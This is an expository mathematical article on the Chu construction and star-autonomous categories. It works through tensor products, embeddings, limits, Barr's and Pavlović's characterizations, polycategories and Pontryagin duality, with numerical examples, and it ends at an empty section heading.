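To pair [A, B] with a ⊗ b′, pass from the pullback to a ⊸ b, evaluate at the point in a, and pair the result with the state in b′ using β. One can also pass to b′ ⊸ a′, evaluate at the state and use α. The two routes agree because the pullback square commutes. The states of the tensor product form the pullback of

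a ⊸ b′ → (a ⊗ b) ⊸ ⊥ ← b ⊸ a′,

so a state of A ⊗ B is a way of turning each point of A into a state of B, together with a matching way of turning each point of B into a state of A.

The unit is U = (I, ⊥), whose pairing is the isomorphism from I ⊗ ⊥ to ⊥. The dualizing object is its dual, D = (⊥, I).

For the intervals A = [2, 4] and B = [3, 8], the states are a′ = 6 and b′ = 2. The pullback [A, B] is the smaller of b − a = 1 and a′ − b′ = 4, which is 1. The states of A ⊸ B are a + b′ = 4, which gives the upper end 10 − 4 = 6, so A ⊸ B = [1, 6]. For the tensor product, the points are 2 + 3 = 5 and the states are the smaller of b′ − a = 0 and a′ − b = 3, so A ⊗ B = [5, 10]. Ordinary interval addition would give [5, 12]. The upper end of A ⊗ B is the larger of 2 + 8 and 4 + 3, so only one term may exceed its minimum at a time. The unit is [0, 0] and the dualizing object is [10, 10].

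### Three maps with one composite

Manzouri (2017), in *The Double Category of Paired Dialgebras on the Chu Category*, lists three things to check: that ⊗ and ⊸ satisfy Hom(A ⊗ B, C) ≅ Hom(B, A ⊸ C), that U is the unit of ⊗, and that D is dualizing. The first is the main one, and the symmetric description used to prove it for pairs of vector spaces works in general.

An arrow from A ⊗ B to C = (c, c′, γ) consists of an arrow f from a ⊗ b to c and an arrow from c′ to the states of A ⊗ B. Those states form a pullback, so an arrow into them is a pair of arrows, one from c′ to a ⊸ b′ and one from c′ to b ⊸ a′, which agree in (a ⊗ b) ⊸ ⊥. By the law in V, we can move a and b to the other side. An arrow from A ⊗ B to C therefore amounts to three arrows of V:

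f: a ⊗ b → c, g: a ⊗ c′ → b′, h: b ⊗ c′ → a′.

The agreement in the pullback means that g and h induce the same arrow from a ⊗ b ⊗ c′ to ⊥, when we follow g by β and h by α. The remaining condition, the equation for an arrow of Chu(V, ⊥), is that f followed by γ induces this same arrow as well. With formal elements x of a, y of b and z of c′, the condition is

γ(f(x, y), z) = β(y, g(x, z)) = α(x, h(y, z)).

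*The 2-Chu-Dialectica construction and the polycategory of multivariable adjunctions* (Shulman, 2018) presents it in this form. We can think of z as a test on the outputs of f. If we fix the first input x, z becomes a test g(x, z) on the second input, and if we fix the second input y, it becomes a test h(y, z) on the first.

The first half of an arrow from B to A ⊸ C = ([A, C], a ⊗ c′) is an arrow from b to the pullback [A, C], which amounts to one arrow from b to a ⊸ c and another from b to c′ ⊸ a′. By the law in V, these correspond to arrows f from a ⊗ b to c and h from b ⊗ c′ to a′, and the pullback requires f and h to induce the same arrow from a ⊗ b ⊗ c′ to ⊥. The second half is an arrow g from a ⊗ c′ to b′, and the equation for an arrow of Chu(V, ⊥) requires g to induce that same arrow. So the two sides of the law consist of the same three arrows subject to the same condition, and they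 differ only in which two of the three the pullback relates.

For the intervals above and C = [c, u], the three arrows are three inequalities. The arrow f requires 5 ≤ c. Since c′ = 10 − u, g requires 2 + (10 − u) ≤ 2, so u ≥ 10, and h requires 3 + (10 − u) ≤ 6, so u ≥ 7. All three hold exactly when there is an arrow from [5, 10] to [c, u]. The interval A ⊸ C runs from the smaller of c − 2 and u − 4 up to u − 2, so an arrow to it from B = [3, 8] requires c ≥ 5, u ≥ 7 and u ≥ 10, which are the same inequalities.

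### The unit, the duals and associativity

Every object of Chu(V, ⊥) is the dual of another, so we lose nothing if we write the target C as E*. Then c is e′ and c′ is e, and an arrow from A ⊗ B to E* consists of three arrows

a ⊗ b → e′, a ⊗ e → b′, b ⊗ e → a′

that induce the same arrow from a ⊗ b ⊗ e to ⊥. Let us call this a three-way pairing of A, B and E. Any two of the objects supply points, and these points combine into a state of the third. The definition treats all three objects alike, and the other properties of the tensor product follow from this symmetry. We also use a standard principle: if two objects have the same arrows to every target, compatibly with composition, they are isomorphic.

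The isomorphism A ⊗ B ≅ B ⊗ A is immediate. To show that U is a unit, we use the three-way pairings of U, B and E. Each consists of arrows b → e′, e → b′ and b ⊗ e → ⊥. Because the pairing of U is the isomorphism I ⊗ ⊥ ≅ ⊥, the third arrow is itself the common composite, so the other two determine it. Those two must induce the same pairing of b with e, so together they form an arrow from B to E*. Hence U ⊗ B and B have the same arrows to every E*, and they are isomorphic.

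The same calculation shows that D is dualizing. Since D = U*, the arrows from B to A ⊸ D correspond to the arrows from A ⊗ B to U*, which are the three-way pairings of A, B and U. By that calculation, with the objects reordered, these correspond to the arrows from B to A*. Therefore A ⊸ D ≅ A*, and the double dual of A with respect to D is A** = A. For D to be dualizing, the canonical arrow from A to its double dual must be an isomorphism, so we must also identify this arrow. It comes from the identity of A*, which as a three-way pairing of A, A* and U consists of α and the identities of a and a′. Exchanging the roles of A and A* leaves this pairing unchanged, so the corresponding arrow from A to A** = A is the identity.

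This step also connects the theorem to a variant of nLab's equivalent definition of a star-autonomous category. Zetzsche (2018), in *Generalised Duality Theory for Monoidal Categories and Applications*, proves that a symmetric monoidal category is star-autonomous if it has an equivalence (−)* with its opposite and an object D such that Hom(A ⊗ B, D) ≅ Hom(A, B*), naturally in A and B.

Associativity involves four objects, A, B, C and E. An arrow from (A ⊗ B) ⊗ C to E* is a three-way pairing of A ⊗ B, C and E. It consists of an arrow from a ⊗ b ⊗ c to e′, an arrow from a ⊗ b ⊗ e to c′, and an arrow from c ⊗ e to the states of A ⊗ B. The last splits into an arrow from a ⊗ c ⊗ e to b′ and an arrow from b ⊗ c ⊗ e to a′. Each of the resulting four arrows combines points of three objects into a state of the fourth, and all four induce the same arrow from a ⊗ b ⊗ c ⊗ e to ⊥. This description does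 not depend on the bracketing, so A ⊗ (B ⊗ C) has the same arrows to E*.

*Non-symmetric ∗-autonomous categories* (Barr 1995) proves associativity by computing the states of both triple products. In the symmetric case, both are the limit of a diagram in which the objects of maps from b ⊗ c to a′, from a ⊗ c to b′ and from a ⊗ b to c′ all map to (a ⊗ b ⊗ c) ⊸ ⊥. In general, the paper does not assume that A ⊗ B ≅ B ⊗ A. Left and right duals then differ, dualizing twice need not return the original object, and an object of the new category is a sequence of objects of V that is infinite in both directions.

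We need pullbacks only for the single objects A ⊗ B and A ⊸ B that represent these families of arrows. Three-way and four-way pairings make sense and compose without pullbacks. nLab's *Chu construction* and Shulman therefore start from a polycategory, whose arrows can have several inputs and several outputs, and then show that pullbacks and internal homs in V give the representing objects.

### The missing coherence theorem

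So far we have treated arrows as the same when they differ only by regrouping, reordering or an application of the law. A full proof must check that these identifications are consistent. For example, the two ways to get from ((A ⊗ B) ⊗ C) ⊗ E to A ⊗ (B ⊗ (C ⊗ E)) by regrouping three factors at a time must agree. As Barr observes, every such question in Chu's thesis reduces to whether a certain diagram in V commutes, and the diagrams contain only arrows that every closed category has.

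Diagrams of that kind that involve only regrouping always commute, by a theorem of Saunders Mac Lane, one of the founders of category theory. With internal homs, some do not. Write x* for x ⊸ ⊥. The canonical arrow x → x** has a dual x*** → x*, and x* has its own canonical arrow x* → x***. The composite x* → x*** → x* is always the identity, but x*** → x* → x*** may not be. For example, if x is the vector space of polynomials and ⊥ is the field, the second composite is not the identity, because it sends everything into the copy of x* inside x***, which is strictly smaller than x***.

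So one needs to know which diagrams commute, and Chu cited Szabo's theorem for this. According to *From Proof Nets to the Free ∗-Autonomous Category*, the problem of completely describing the free closed category, in which a diagram commutes only if it commutes in every closed category, generated a sizeable literature over 35 years. Barr stays out of the debate over Szabo's claims because Chu's theorem needs much less than a complete description.

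His first repair is to assume that the unit I generates V, meaning that the arrows out of I distinguish any two different parallel arrows. The arrows from I to a set are its elements, and those from I to a vector space are its vectors. Complete inf-semilattices also satisfy the assumption, since an inf-preserving function from the unit 2 to L must send 1 to the top and can send 0 to any element.

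Under this assumption we can check equations on elements, even for tensor products. Let p and q be arrows from x ⊗ y to z. By the law, they correspond to arrows from y to x ⊸ z, which are equal if they agree on every element t of y. Their values at t are arrows from x to z, which are equal if they agree on every element s of x. So p = q whenever p(s ⊗ t) = q(s ⊗ t) for all s and t, although x ⊗ y may contain many elements that are not of the form s ⊗ t. We can then describe each structural arrow by a formula. For example, evaluation sends s ⊗ φ to φ(s). To decide whether a diagram commutes, we follow an element along both routes and compare the results.

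The assumption excludes some categories, including Chu(Set, {0, 1}). The arrows from its unit to a Chu space correspond to the points of that space, so they do not separate two morphisms that agree on points but differ on states. If a matrix has two equal columns, one such pair is the identity and the morphism that fixes the points and swaps those columns.

Barr's second repair, Jay's theorem of 1989, has no such restriction. It is a result about proofs that justifies calculating with formal elements in any closed category, whether or not its objects have enough actual elements. The equation with x, y and z above can therefore be used to state the condition on three arrows in general. Shulman's approach also avoids much of the difficulty. It starts with arrows of several variables, whose composition does not involve ⊗ in Chu(V, ⊥), and characterizes A ⊗ B by the arrows out of it. The regrouping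 isomorphisms are then the unique ones compatible with those arrows, so different routes between the same two bracketings agree.

### How V sits inside Chu(V, ⊥)

The embedding sends an object v of V to

i(v) = (v, v ⊸ ⊥),

with evaluation as the pairing. A set v becomes the matrix whose points are the elements of v and whose states are all functions from v to K. Let p be the projection from Chu(V, ⊥) to V that sends A = (a, a′, α) to its points a.

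An arrow from i(v) to A consists of an arrow f from v to a and an arrow f′ from a′ to v ⊸ ⊥, subject to the equation

α ∘ (f ⊗ a′) = ev ∘ (v ⊗ f′),

where ev is evaluation. The right-hand side is the arrow from v ⊗ a′ to ⊥ that corresponds to f′ under the law. Whatever f is, exactly one f′ satisfies the equation, namely the arrow that corresponds to the left-hand side. Hence

Hom(i(v), A) ≅ Hom(v, p(A)),

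so i is left adjoint to p. If A = i(w), this becomes Hom(i(v), i(w)) ≅ Hom(v, w), which makes i a full embedding. By duality, the opposite of V also has a full embedding, which sends v to i(v)* = (v ⊸ ⊥, v).

The embedding preserves the tensor product and its unit. The states of i(v) ⊗ i(w) form the pullback of v ⊸ (w ⊸ ⊥) and w ⊸ (v ⊸ ⊥) over (v ⊗ w) ⊸ ⊥. Both maps to (v ⊗ w) ⊸ ⊥ are isomorphisms, so the pullback is also (v ⊗ w) ⊸ ⊥, and the tensor product is i(v ⊗ w). For the unit, i(I) = (I, I ⊸ ⊥) ≅ (I, ⊥) = U. *On Monadic Vector-Valued Integration* (2024) includes these properties in its version of the theorem.

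The functor i does not preserve internal homs in general. Both i(v) ⊸ i(w) and i(v ⊸ w) have points v ⊸ w, but the states of the first are v ⊗ (w ⊸ ⊥), whereas those of the second are (v ⊸ w) ⊸ ⊥. For example, let V be the category of sets and K = {0, 1}, and take a two-element set v and a one-element set w. Then both objects have one point, but i(v) ⊸ i(w) has 2 × 2 = 4 states and i(v ⊸ w) has two. The four columns of i(v) ⊸ i(w) have entries 0, 0, 1 and 1, so the extra states here only repeat columns.

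The embedding i does not preserve duals in general either, which is why the construction can add duals to a category that lacks them. The dual of i(v) is (v ⊸ ⊥, v), whose object of states is v itself. Taking the dual in V first and then embedding gives i(v ⊸ ⊥), whose object of states is the double dual of v. The two agree exactly when the canonical arrow from v to its double dual in V is an isomorphism, which for vector spaces means that v is finite-dimensional. The space of polynomials is not isomorphic to its double dual in V, but the double dual of its image in Chu(V, ⊥) is that same image.

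Taking v = I shows when the embedding sends ⊥ to the dualizing object. The dual of i(I) is D = (⊥, I), and i(I ⊸ ⊥) = i(⊥) = (⊥, ⊥ ⊸ ⊥). So i(⊥) is the dualizing object exactly when the canonical arrow from I to ⊥ ⊸ ⊥ is an isomorphism, which is also nLab's condition. This holds for vector spaces with the field as ⊥, since the linear maps from the field to itself are multiplications by scalars. It also holds in the budget example, where 10 − 10 = 0. It fails for sets when K = {0, 1}, because there are four functions from K to itself and I has one element. In that case the dualizing object is a matrix with two points and one state, while i(K) has two points and four states.

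The construction adjoins all possible duals of the objects of V, as Barr says, but it also adds other objects. The swap matrix, for example, is neither an embedded set nor the dual of one. It has two points and two states, whereas an embedded two-element set has two points and four states, and its dual has four points and two states. Any object A has an arrow from i(a) that is the identity on points and an arrow to i(a′)* that is the identity on states, so it lies between an embedded object and the dual of one. In the interval example, these arrows run from [a, a] to [a, u] and from [a, u] to [u, u].

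The extra objects appear even if V is already star-autonomous, with dualizing object ⊥. A pairing of a with a′ is the same as an arrow from a to a′ ⊸ ⊥, and every object of V has the form a′ ⊸ ⊥. The objects of Chu(V, ⊥) are therefore the arrows of V, and its arrows are commutative squares in V. For finite-dimensional vector spaces, the construction produces the category whose objects are linear maps, in which the original spaces appear as identity maps and duality transposes each map. The intervals in the budget example are another case, since an arrow from a to u there is the fact that a ≤ u.

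### Sums, products and completeness

A sum of objects of a category is an object S with an arrow from each of them, such that an arrow out of S amounts to one arrow out of each. For sets it is the disjoint union. A product has the reverse property, and for sets it is the set of tuples. In Chu(V, ⊥), the sum of a family of objects Aⱼ = (aⱼ, aⱼ′, αⱼ) is

(Σ aⱼ, Π aⱼ′),

with the sum of the points and the product of the states. To define the pairing, note that ⊗ has a right adjoint and therefore preserves sums, so the points tensored with the states are the sum of the objects aⱼ ⊗ Π aₖ′. On the j-th of these, project to aⱼ′ and apply αⱼ. For matrices, a point of the sum is a point of one of the spaces, a state is a choice of one state from every space, and the entry pairs the point with the state chosen from its own space.

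The proof is a comparison of arrows. An arrow from this object to C consists of an arrow from Σ aⱼ to c and an arrow from c′ to Π aⱼ′. These amount to families of arrows from aⱼ to c and from c′ to aⱼ′, and the equation that links the two halves holds for the whole exactly when it holds for each j. Duality exchanges sums with products, so the product is

(Π aⱼ, Σ aⱼ′).

The sum of a 3 by 2 matrix and a 4 by 5 matrix is thus a 7 by 10 matrix, and their product is a 12 by 7 matrix.

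Given two arrows (f, f′) and (g, g′) from A to B, we can also form their coequalizer, which identifies their results in the most economical way. Its points are the coequalizer of f and g in V, which for sets is b with f(x) and g(x) merged for every x. Its states are the equalizer of f′ and g′, which for sets is the set of states of B that f′ and g′ send to the same state of A. A surviving state gives f(x) and g(x) the same value, since both values are equal to the pairing of x with that one state of A, so the merged matrix is well defined. (In Barr's text a misprint pairs f with f′ and g with g′ at this point.)

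For example, the two points of the swap matrix correspond to two morphisms from the unit U, whose states are 0 and 1. The first sends the matrix's states e₁ and e₂ back to 0 and 1 respectively, and the second sends them back to 1 and 0. The morphisms agree on no state, so their coequalizer has one point and no states.

Sums and coequalizers suffice to build all colimits, and duality turns colimits into limits. This proves Barr's completeness theorem, that Chu(V, ⊥) has all limits and colimits if V does. Manzouri proves in one step that the points of an arbitrary colimit are the colimit of the points, and its states are the limit of the states. The pairing exists because the functor that sends x to x ⊸ ⊥ turns colimits into limits.

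Barr remarks that completeness or cocompleteness of V alone would not be enough. Both are necessary, because V embeds in Chu(V, ⊥) as a full subcategory whose inclusion has a right adjoint, and such a subcategory inherits every limit and colimit that the larger category has. If Chu(V, ⊥) has all limits, it has all colimits by duality, and so V has both. For example, the category of finite-dimensional vector spaces lacks infinite sums, so when V is this category, Chu(V, ⊥) lacks them too for every choice of ⊥.

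The formulas also apply to each kind of limit separately. We form a pullback in Chu(V, ⊥) from the pullback of the points and the pushout of the states, where a pushout is a pullback with all the arrows reversed. So if V has pullbacks and pushouts, Chu(V, ⊥) is again a closed category with pullbacks, and Chu's theorem applies to it with any of its objects as the new ⊥.

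## A single value: the case from which the others can be rebuilt

The formulas for ⊗ and ⊸ become much simpler when the value object is the terminal object 1. For sets, 1 has one element, so a matrix is determined by its sets of rows and columns. In general, any two objects a and a′ have exactly one pairing a ⊗ a′ → 1, and every equation between arrows into 1 holds. So an object of Chu(V, 1) is any pair (a, a′) of objects of V, and an arrow from (a, a′) to (b, b′) is any arrow from a to b together with any arrow from b′ to a′, which means that Chu(V, 1) is V × Vᵒᵖ.

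Anyone who wanted a self-dual category containing V might first try V × Vᵒᵖ. Swapping the coordinates gives a duality for any V, and V embeds as the pairs (v, 1). In 1996 Barr showed that the whole Chu construction can be derived from this starting point, without using Mackey's pairs. When he retold the argument in his history, he called it a rational but incorrect reconstruction, because nobody had actually found the construction that way.

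### Why V × Vᵒᵖ is closed

The obvious tensor product of (a, a′) and (b, b′) in V × Vᵒᵖ is (a ⊗ b, a′ ⊗ b′), but it usually has no internal hom. In a closed category, tensoring with a fixed object is a left adjoint, so it preserves sums. The sum of (b, b′) and (c, c′) in V × Vᵒᵖ is (b + c, b′ × c′), so tensoring in the second coordinate would have to preserve products. This fails for sets with × as the tensor product. If a′ has two elements and b′ and c′ have one each, then a′ × (b′ × c′) has two elements, but (a′ × b′) × (a′ × c′) has four.

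Barr finds the right tensor product by solving for two unknowns, as he did for vector spaces. Arrows from A to B are pairs of arrows with no condition, so the points of A ⊸ B should be (a ⊸ b) × (b′ ⊸ a′). The natural guess for the points of A ⊗ B is a ⊗ b. The identity A ⊗ B ≅ (A ⊸ B*)* then supplies the rest:

A ⊗ B = (a ⊗ b, (a ⊸ b′) × (b ⊸ a′)) and A ⊸ B = ((a ⊸ b) × (b′ ⊸ a′), a ⊗ b′).

The 1996 paper misprints × as ⊗ in the states of A ⊗ B. The unit is (I, 1) and the dualizing object is (1, I). The general formulas reduce to these, because a pullback over (a ⊗ b) ⊸ 1 ≅ 1 is a product. The three arrows that make up an arrow from A ⊗ B to C do not have to satisfy any equation here, so listing them is enough to prove that Hom(A ⊗ B, C) ≅ Hom(B, A ⊸ C).

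This tensor product never combines two states directly. Instead, a state of A ⊗ B turns points of each factor into states of the other. If A has 2 points and 3 states and B has 4 points and 5 states, then A ⊗ B has 8 points and 5² × 3⁴ = 2025 states. Preservation of sums is now a law of exponents. Using the letters for the sizes of the sets, A ⊗ (B + C) has

(b′c′)ᵃ · (a′)ᵇ⁺ᶜ = (b′)ᵃ(a′)ᵇ · (c′)ᵃ(a′)ᶜ

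states, as does (A ⊗ B) + (A ⊗ C). For Barr the crucial fact is that Vᵒᵖ is enriched over V, meaning that the arrows between any two objects of Vᵒᵖ form an object of V. This holds even though Vᵒᵖ itself is usually not closed.

### The pairing as an action

Barr uses monoids to recover the other value objects. A monoid in a category with a tensor product is an object M with a multiplication M ⊗ M → M and an arrow from the tensor unit to M that satisfy the associative and unit laws. In the category of abelian groups, a monoid is a ring. An action of M on an object A is an arrow M ⊗ A → A for which the unit does nothing and acting twice is the same as multiplying first and acting once. The actions of a ring are its modules.

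For every object ⊥ of V, the pair M = (I, ⊥) is a commutative monoid in V × Vᵒᵖ. Its unit is an arrow from (I, 1) to (I, ⊥), which consists of the identity of I and the only arrow from ⊥ to 1. For the multiplication, the tensor formula gives

M ⊗ M = (I ⊗ I, (I ⊸ ⊥) × (I ⊸ ⊥)) ≅ (I, ⊥ × ⊥).

An arrow from this to M needs an arrow from I to I and, in the other direction, an arrow from ⊥ to ⊥ × ⊥. We take the identity and the diagonal, which for sets sends k to (k, k). The monoid laws then reduce to facts about copying that hold for every ⊥. For example, copying a value and discarding one of the copies leaves the value unchanged.

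Now let M act on A = (a, a′). We have

M ⊗ A = (I ⊗ a, (I ⊸ a′) × (a ⊸ ⊥)) ≅ (a, a′ × (a ⊸ ⊥)),

so an arrow from M ⊗ A to A consists of three arrows of V, from a to a, from a′ to a′, and from a′ to a ⊸ ⊥. The unit law forces the arrows a → a and a′ → a′ to be identities and puts no condition on a′ → a ⊸ ⊥. The associative law adds nothing, since both sides send a state e to e together with two copies of its image in a ⊸ ⊥. An action of M on (a, a′) is therefore exactly an arrow from a′ to a ⊸ ⊥, which is the same as a pairing a ⊗ a′ → ⊥.

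For sets, an action of (I, K) fills in the blank grid with entries from K. If A has two points and two states, and K = {0, 1}, then M ⊗ A has two points and 2 × 4 = 8 states, so there are 2² × 8² = 256 arrows from M ⊗ A to A. Only 16 of these satisfy the unit law, one for each two-by-two table of zeros and ones.

An arrow (f, f′) from A to B in V × Vᵒᵖ respects the actions if acting before applying the arrow gives the same result as acting after. Both routes send a state y of B to f′(y) together with a function, which is x ↦ α(x, f′(y)) on one route and x ↦ β(f(x), y) on the other. These functions agree for every y exactly when (f, f′) is a Chu morphism, so the category of actions of (I, ⊥) is Chu(V, ⊥).

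Modules over a commutative ring have their own tensor product, which we get from the tensor product of abelian groups by identifying rm ⊗ n with m ⊗ rn. The same recipe works for a commutative monoid in a star-autonomous category, provided that the necessary equalizers and coequalizers exist, and the category of actions is again star-autonomous. (Barr omits the proofs and refers to earlier work by Street and Koslowski.)

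In our case the recipe gives the pullback of the general theorem. It does not change the points a ⊗ b, because M acts on points as the identity. A state of A ⊗ B in V × Vᵒᵖ is a pair of maps s: a → b′ and t: b → a′. The action on A sends this state to the pairing α(x, t(y)), the action on B sends it to β(y, s(x)), and the recipe keeps the states for which these are equal. The new dualizing object is M* = (⊥, I).

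The reconstruction assumes that V has a terminal object and products, so unlike Chu's theorem it leaves out the budget example.

### When the order of the factors matters

Barr first noticed the connection with modules in the case where A ⊗ B and B ⊗ A can differ, which is also where the connection saves the most work. In this case a category can have two internal homs, one for each side of the tensor product, and so two duals for each object.

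A group gives a simple example. Take its elements as objects, with only identity arrows, and let x ⊗ y be the product xy. If r is the dualizing object, the two duals of x are x⁻¹r and rx⁻¹. Taking one dual and then the other returns x, but taking the first twice gives r⁻¹xr, and taking the second twice gives rxr⁻¹. For instance, take the group of invertible maps of the real line, where xy means "first x, then y". Let x add 1 and r double. Then r⁻¹xr halves, adds 1 and doubles, so it adds 2. Taking the first dual twice more gives the map that adds 4, and the sequence never returns to x.

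A general construction must therefore provide for infinitely many duals. In 1995 Barr did this with two-way infinite sequences (…, v₋₁, v₀, v₁, …), each with a pairing vᵢ ⊗ vᵢ₊₁ → ⊥ for every i. A dual is the same sequence shifted by one place. The proofs required many index calculations. The 1996 version starts instead from V × Vᵒᵖ and a symmetry σ of V, an invertible functor from V to itself that preserves all the structure. The two duals of (a, a′) are (a′, σ⁻¹a) and (σa′, a), so dualizing twice in the same way applies σ⁻¹ or σ to both coordinates.

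A monoid such as (I, ⊥) can now act from the left and from the right, as a non-commutative ring does on a two-sided module. A two-sided action of (I, ⊥) on (a, a′) amounts to two pairings, a ⊗ a′ → ⊥ and σa′ ⊗ a → ⊥. Replacing V by the category of two-way infinite sequences of its objects, and letting σ shift a sequence by one place, recovers the construction of 1995. The pairings then link aₙ with a′ₙ and a′ₙ₋₁ with aₙ, and interleaving the two sequences gives a single one in which each term pairs with the next. The theory of two-sided modules supplies the tensor product and both internal homs, so the index calculations are no longer needed.

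For some value objects, pairs are still enough. Barr calls ⊥ cyclic if the two internal homs into ⊥ are naturally isomorphic, which means that a pairing a ⊗ a′ → ⊥ determines a pairing a′ ⊗ a → ⊥. The terminal object is always cyclic. If V consists of the relations on a set, with composition as the tensor product, there are exactly two cyclic objects, the relation that always holds and the relation ≠. The relation ≠ is cyclic because R followed by S relates no element to itself exactly when S followed by R does.

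### Duals in the cofree way

Before Pavlović, nobody had shown that the Chu construction was the smallest or the largest category with some property, and he conceded that a critic could still call it ad hoc. His 1997 theorem characterizes the construction by the functors into it.

A problem about sets has the same shape. Given a set X, we want a set with an involution, a function * from the set to itself such that s** = s. There are two standard ways to make one. The free way takes two copies of X and lets the involution exchange x with its copy x*. The cofree way takes X × X and lets (x, y)* = (y, x). If S is any set with an involution, each function F from S to X corresponds to exactly one involution-preserving function from S to X × X, namely

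s ↦ (F(s), F(s*)).

The map into the cofree set sends each s to a pair, the value of F at s and its value at the dual of s. If we ask for an invertible function instead of an involution, the cofree set consists of the two-way infinite sequences in X, with the shift as the function. Barr's construction for non-symmetric tensor products follows this pattern.

Now let S be a star-autonomous category with dualizing object ⊥ₛ, and let F be a functor from S to V. Pavlović requires F to preserve the closed structure only in a lax sense. It comes with arrows

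I → F(I), F(s) ⊗ F(t) → F(s ⊗ t), F(s ⊸ t) → F(s) ⊸ F(t) and F(⊥ₛ) → ⊥,

which satisfy coherence conditions but need not be isomorphisms. Such an F corresponds to a functor from S to Chu(V, ⊥) that preserves duals. It sends s to the pair (F(s), F(s*)), with the pairing

F(s) ⊗ F(s*) → F(s ⊗ s*) → F(⊥ₛ) → ⊥.

For example, let S be the category of finite-dimensional vector spaces, V the category of sets, and F the functor that sends a space to its set of vectors. The arrow F(s) × F(t) → F(s ⊗ t) sends (v, w) to v ⊗ w and is not an isomorphism in general. If ⊥ is the set of scalars, the corresponding functor sends a space to the matrix whose points are its vectors v, whose states are its linear functionals φ, and whose entry at (v, φ) is φ(v).

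The Chu construction is right adjoint to the inclusion of star-autonomous categories into closed categories with a chosen object. The maps must be lax because they have to include the projection p from Chu(V, ⊥) to V, which keeps only the points and does not preserve internal homs. For example, the swap matrix has two morphisms to itself, but its set of points has four functions to itself. Pavlović assumes that V has pushouts as well as pullbacks, which allows the construction to be repeated.

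Repeating the construction leads to the other half of the theorem, which concerns coalgebras. For the cofree involution, a coalgebra is a set X with a function x ↦ (x, t(x)) that is compatible with forming the cofree set twice. Compatibility means that t(t(x)) = x, so a coalgebra is a set with an involution. For the Chu construction, a coalgebra is a functor v ↦ (v, k(v)) from V to Chu(V, ⊥) that satisfies the analogous conditions up to isomorphism. Its pairing v ⊗ k(v) → ⊥ corresponds to an arrow from k(v) to v ⊸ ⊥. Pavlović proves that this arrow is an isomorphism, so k(v) is the dual of v in the usual sense, and dualizing twice returns v. The coalgebras are therefore exactly the star-autonomous categories.

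V with a given ⊥ has at most one coalgebra structure up to isomorphism, whereas a set usually has many involutions. Being star-autonomous is therefore a property of V once ⊥ is fixed.

Pavlović says that the setting for this universal property was itself criticized as ad hoc in an earlier version of the paper. In response, he derives the theorem in stages from the comma construction and adds the closed structure only in the last stage. The same pattern first turns arbitrary functors into equivalences, then turns self-adjoint functors into dualities.

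### Arrows with several outputs

With polycategories, we don't need to choose lax maps. From V and ⊥ we can make a polycategory whose arrows have at most one output. An arrow (a, b) → c is an arrow of V from a ⊗ b to c, and an arrow from (a, b) to the empty list is an arrow of V from a ⊗ b to ⊥. A functor F between two such polycategories only has to preserve arrows and their composition. It sends the universal arrow (a, b) → a ⊗ b to an arrow from F(a) ⊗ F(b) to F(a ⊗ b), and the other lax arrows arise in the same way.

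Shulman (2020) proves in *∗-Autonomous Envelopes and Conservativity* that the Chu construction is right adjoint to the functor that takes a polycategory with duals and discards every arrow with two or more outputs. This version of Pavlović's theorem needs neither pullbacks nor internal homs, and its correspondences hold exactly, not just up to isomorphism.

A calculation on nLab derives the definition of a Chu space from this adjunction. The free polycategory with duals on one object x consists of the objects x and x*, their identities, and two duality arrows, (x, x*) → and → (x, x*). We discard → (x, x*) because it has two outputs. A functor from what remains to V chooses two objects a and a′ and an arrow a ⊗ a′ → ⊥. By the adjunction, these choices are the objects of the cofree category. If we start with a free arrow x → y, what remains also contains its dual y* → x* and an arrow (x, y*)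 →, which we get by composing either x → y or y* → x* with a duality arrow. A functor to V now chooses f, f′ and the single pairing that both induce, and these choices together are a Chu morphism.

Shulman proves that the functor from a closed category to the star-autonomous category it freely generates is a full embedding. Unlike the embedding i, this functor preserves internal homs as well as tensor products. His proof still uses a Chu construction. Martin Hyland had embedded any polycategory P in Chu(Mod, P). Here Mod is the closed category of modules over P, which are families of sets on which the arrows of P act, and the value object is P acting on its own arrows. Shulman modifies this embedding so that it preserves the tensor products and internal homs.

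In his 2018 paper, Shulman also replaces objects with categories and lets pairings take values in Set. A category C becomes the pair (Cᵒᵖ, C), whose pairing sends two objects to the set of arrows between them. If we require isomorphisms instead of equalities, a Chu morphism from C to D consists of functors F and G with Hom(F(a), b) ≅ Hom(a, G(b)), which is an adjunction. Valeria de Paiva's Dialectica categories, which grew out of Gödel's work on the consistency of arithmetic, replace the equality in the definition of a Chu morphism with an inequality. Shulman obtains the Chu and Dialectica constructions as cases of a single one.

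The recent paper *A BV-Category of Spacetime Interventions* proves that the Chu construction is a strong monoidal 2-functor. This means that combining two closed categories and then applying the construction gives the same result, up to isomorphism, as applying it to each and then combining the results. This is easy to see for the product V × W, because a pairing in V × W is a pairing in V together with a pairing in W.

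## Abelian groups and the circle: Pontryagin duality

The duality for abelian groups is much older than star-autonomous categories. It uses the circle group T, the real numbers modulo 1 under addition, so that ¾ + ½ = ¼. A character of an abelian group A is a homomorphism from A to T, and the characters of A form a group under pointwise addition. Characters are the analogue for abelian groups of linear functionals on vector spaces. If we take V to be the category Ab of abelian groups and ⊥ to be T, the Chu construction extends this duality to a star-autonomous category.

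### Two computations

Every homomorphism from the integers ℤ to T has the form n ↦ nθ, where θ is its value at 1 and can be any point of the circle. The characters of ℤ therefore form a copy of T. T has a vast number of homomorphisms to itself, but only the maps t ↦ nt for integers n are continuous, so the continuous characters of T form a copy of ℤ. The pairing ⟨n, θ⟩ = nθ gives both groups of characters. As a matrix, it has a row for every integer and a column for every point of the circle.

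For the cyclic group ℤ/4, the value x of a character at 1 must satisfy 4x = 0, so x is 0, ¼, ½ or ¾. If we number these characters k = 0, 1, 2, 3, the pairing of j with k is jk/4:

| | k = 0 | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **j = 0** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **j = 1** | 0 | ¼ | ½ | ¾ |
| **j = 2** | 0 | ½ | 0 | ½ |
| **j = 3** | 0 | ¾ | ½ | ¼ |

Transposing the table leaves it unchanged, so ℤ/4 pairs with itself. The same holds for ℤ/n, whose table has entries jk/n. Every finite abelian group is a product of cyclic groups, so each one is isomorphic to its character group.

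Lev Pontryagin and Egbert van Kampen proved the classical duality theorem for locally compact abelian groups in the 1930s. These are the abelian topological groups in which every point has a compact neighbourhood, such as the line ℝ, the circle T, and any discrete abelian group. The continuous characters of such a group L form another locally compact abelian group, its Pontryagin dual, and the dual of the dual is L again. The dual of a discrete group is compact and vice versa. For example, ℤ and T are dual to each other. The line is its own dual, under the pairing that sends (x, y) to xy modulo 1.

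### The missing groups of homomorphisms

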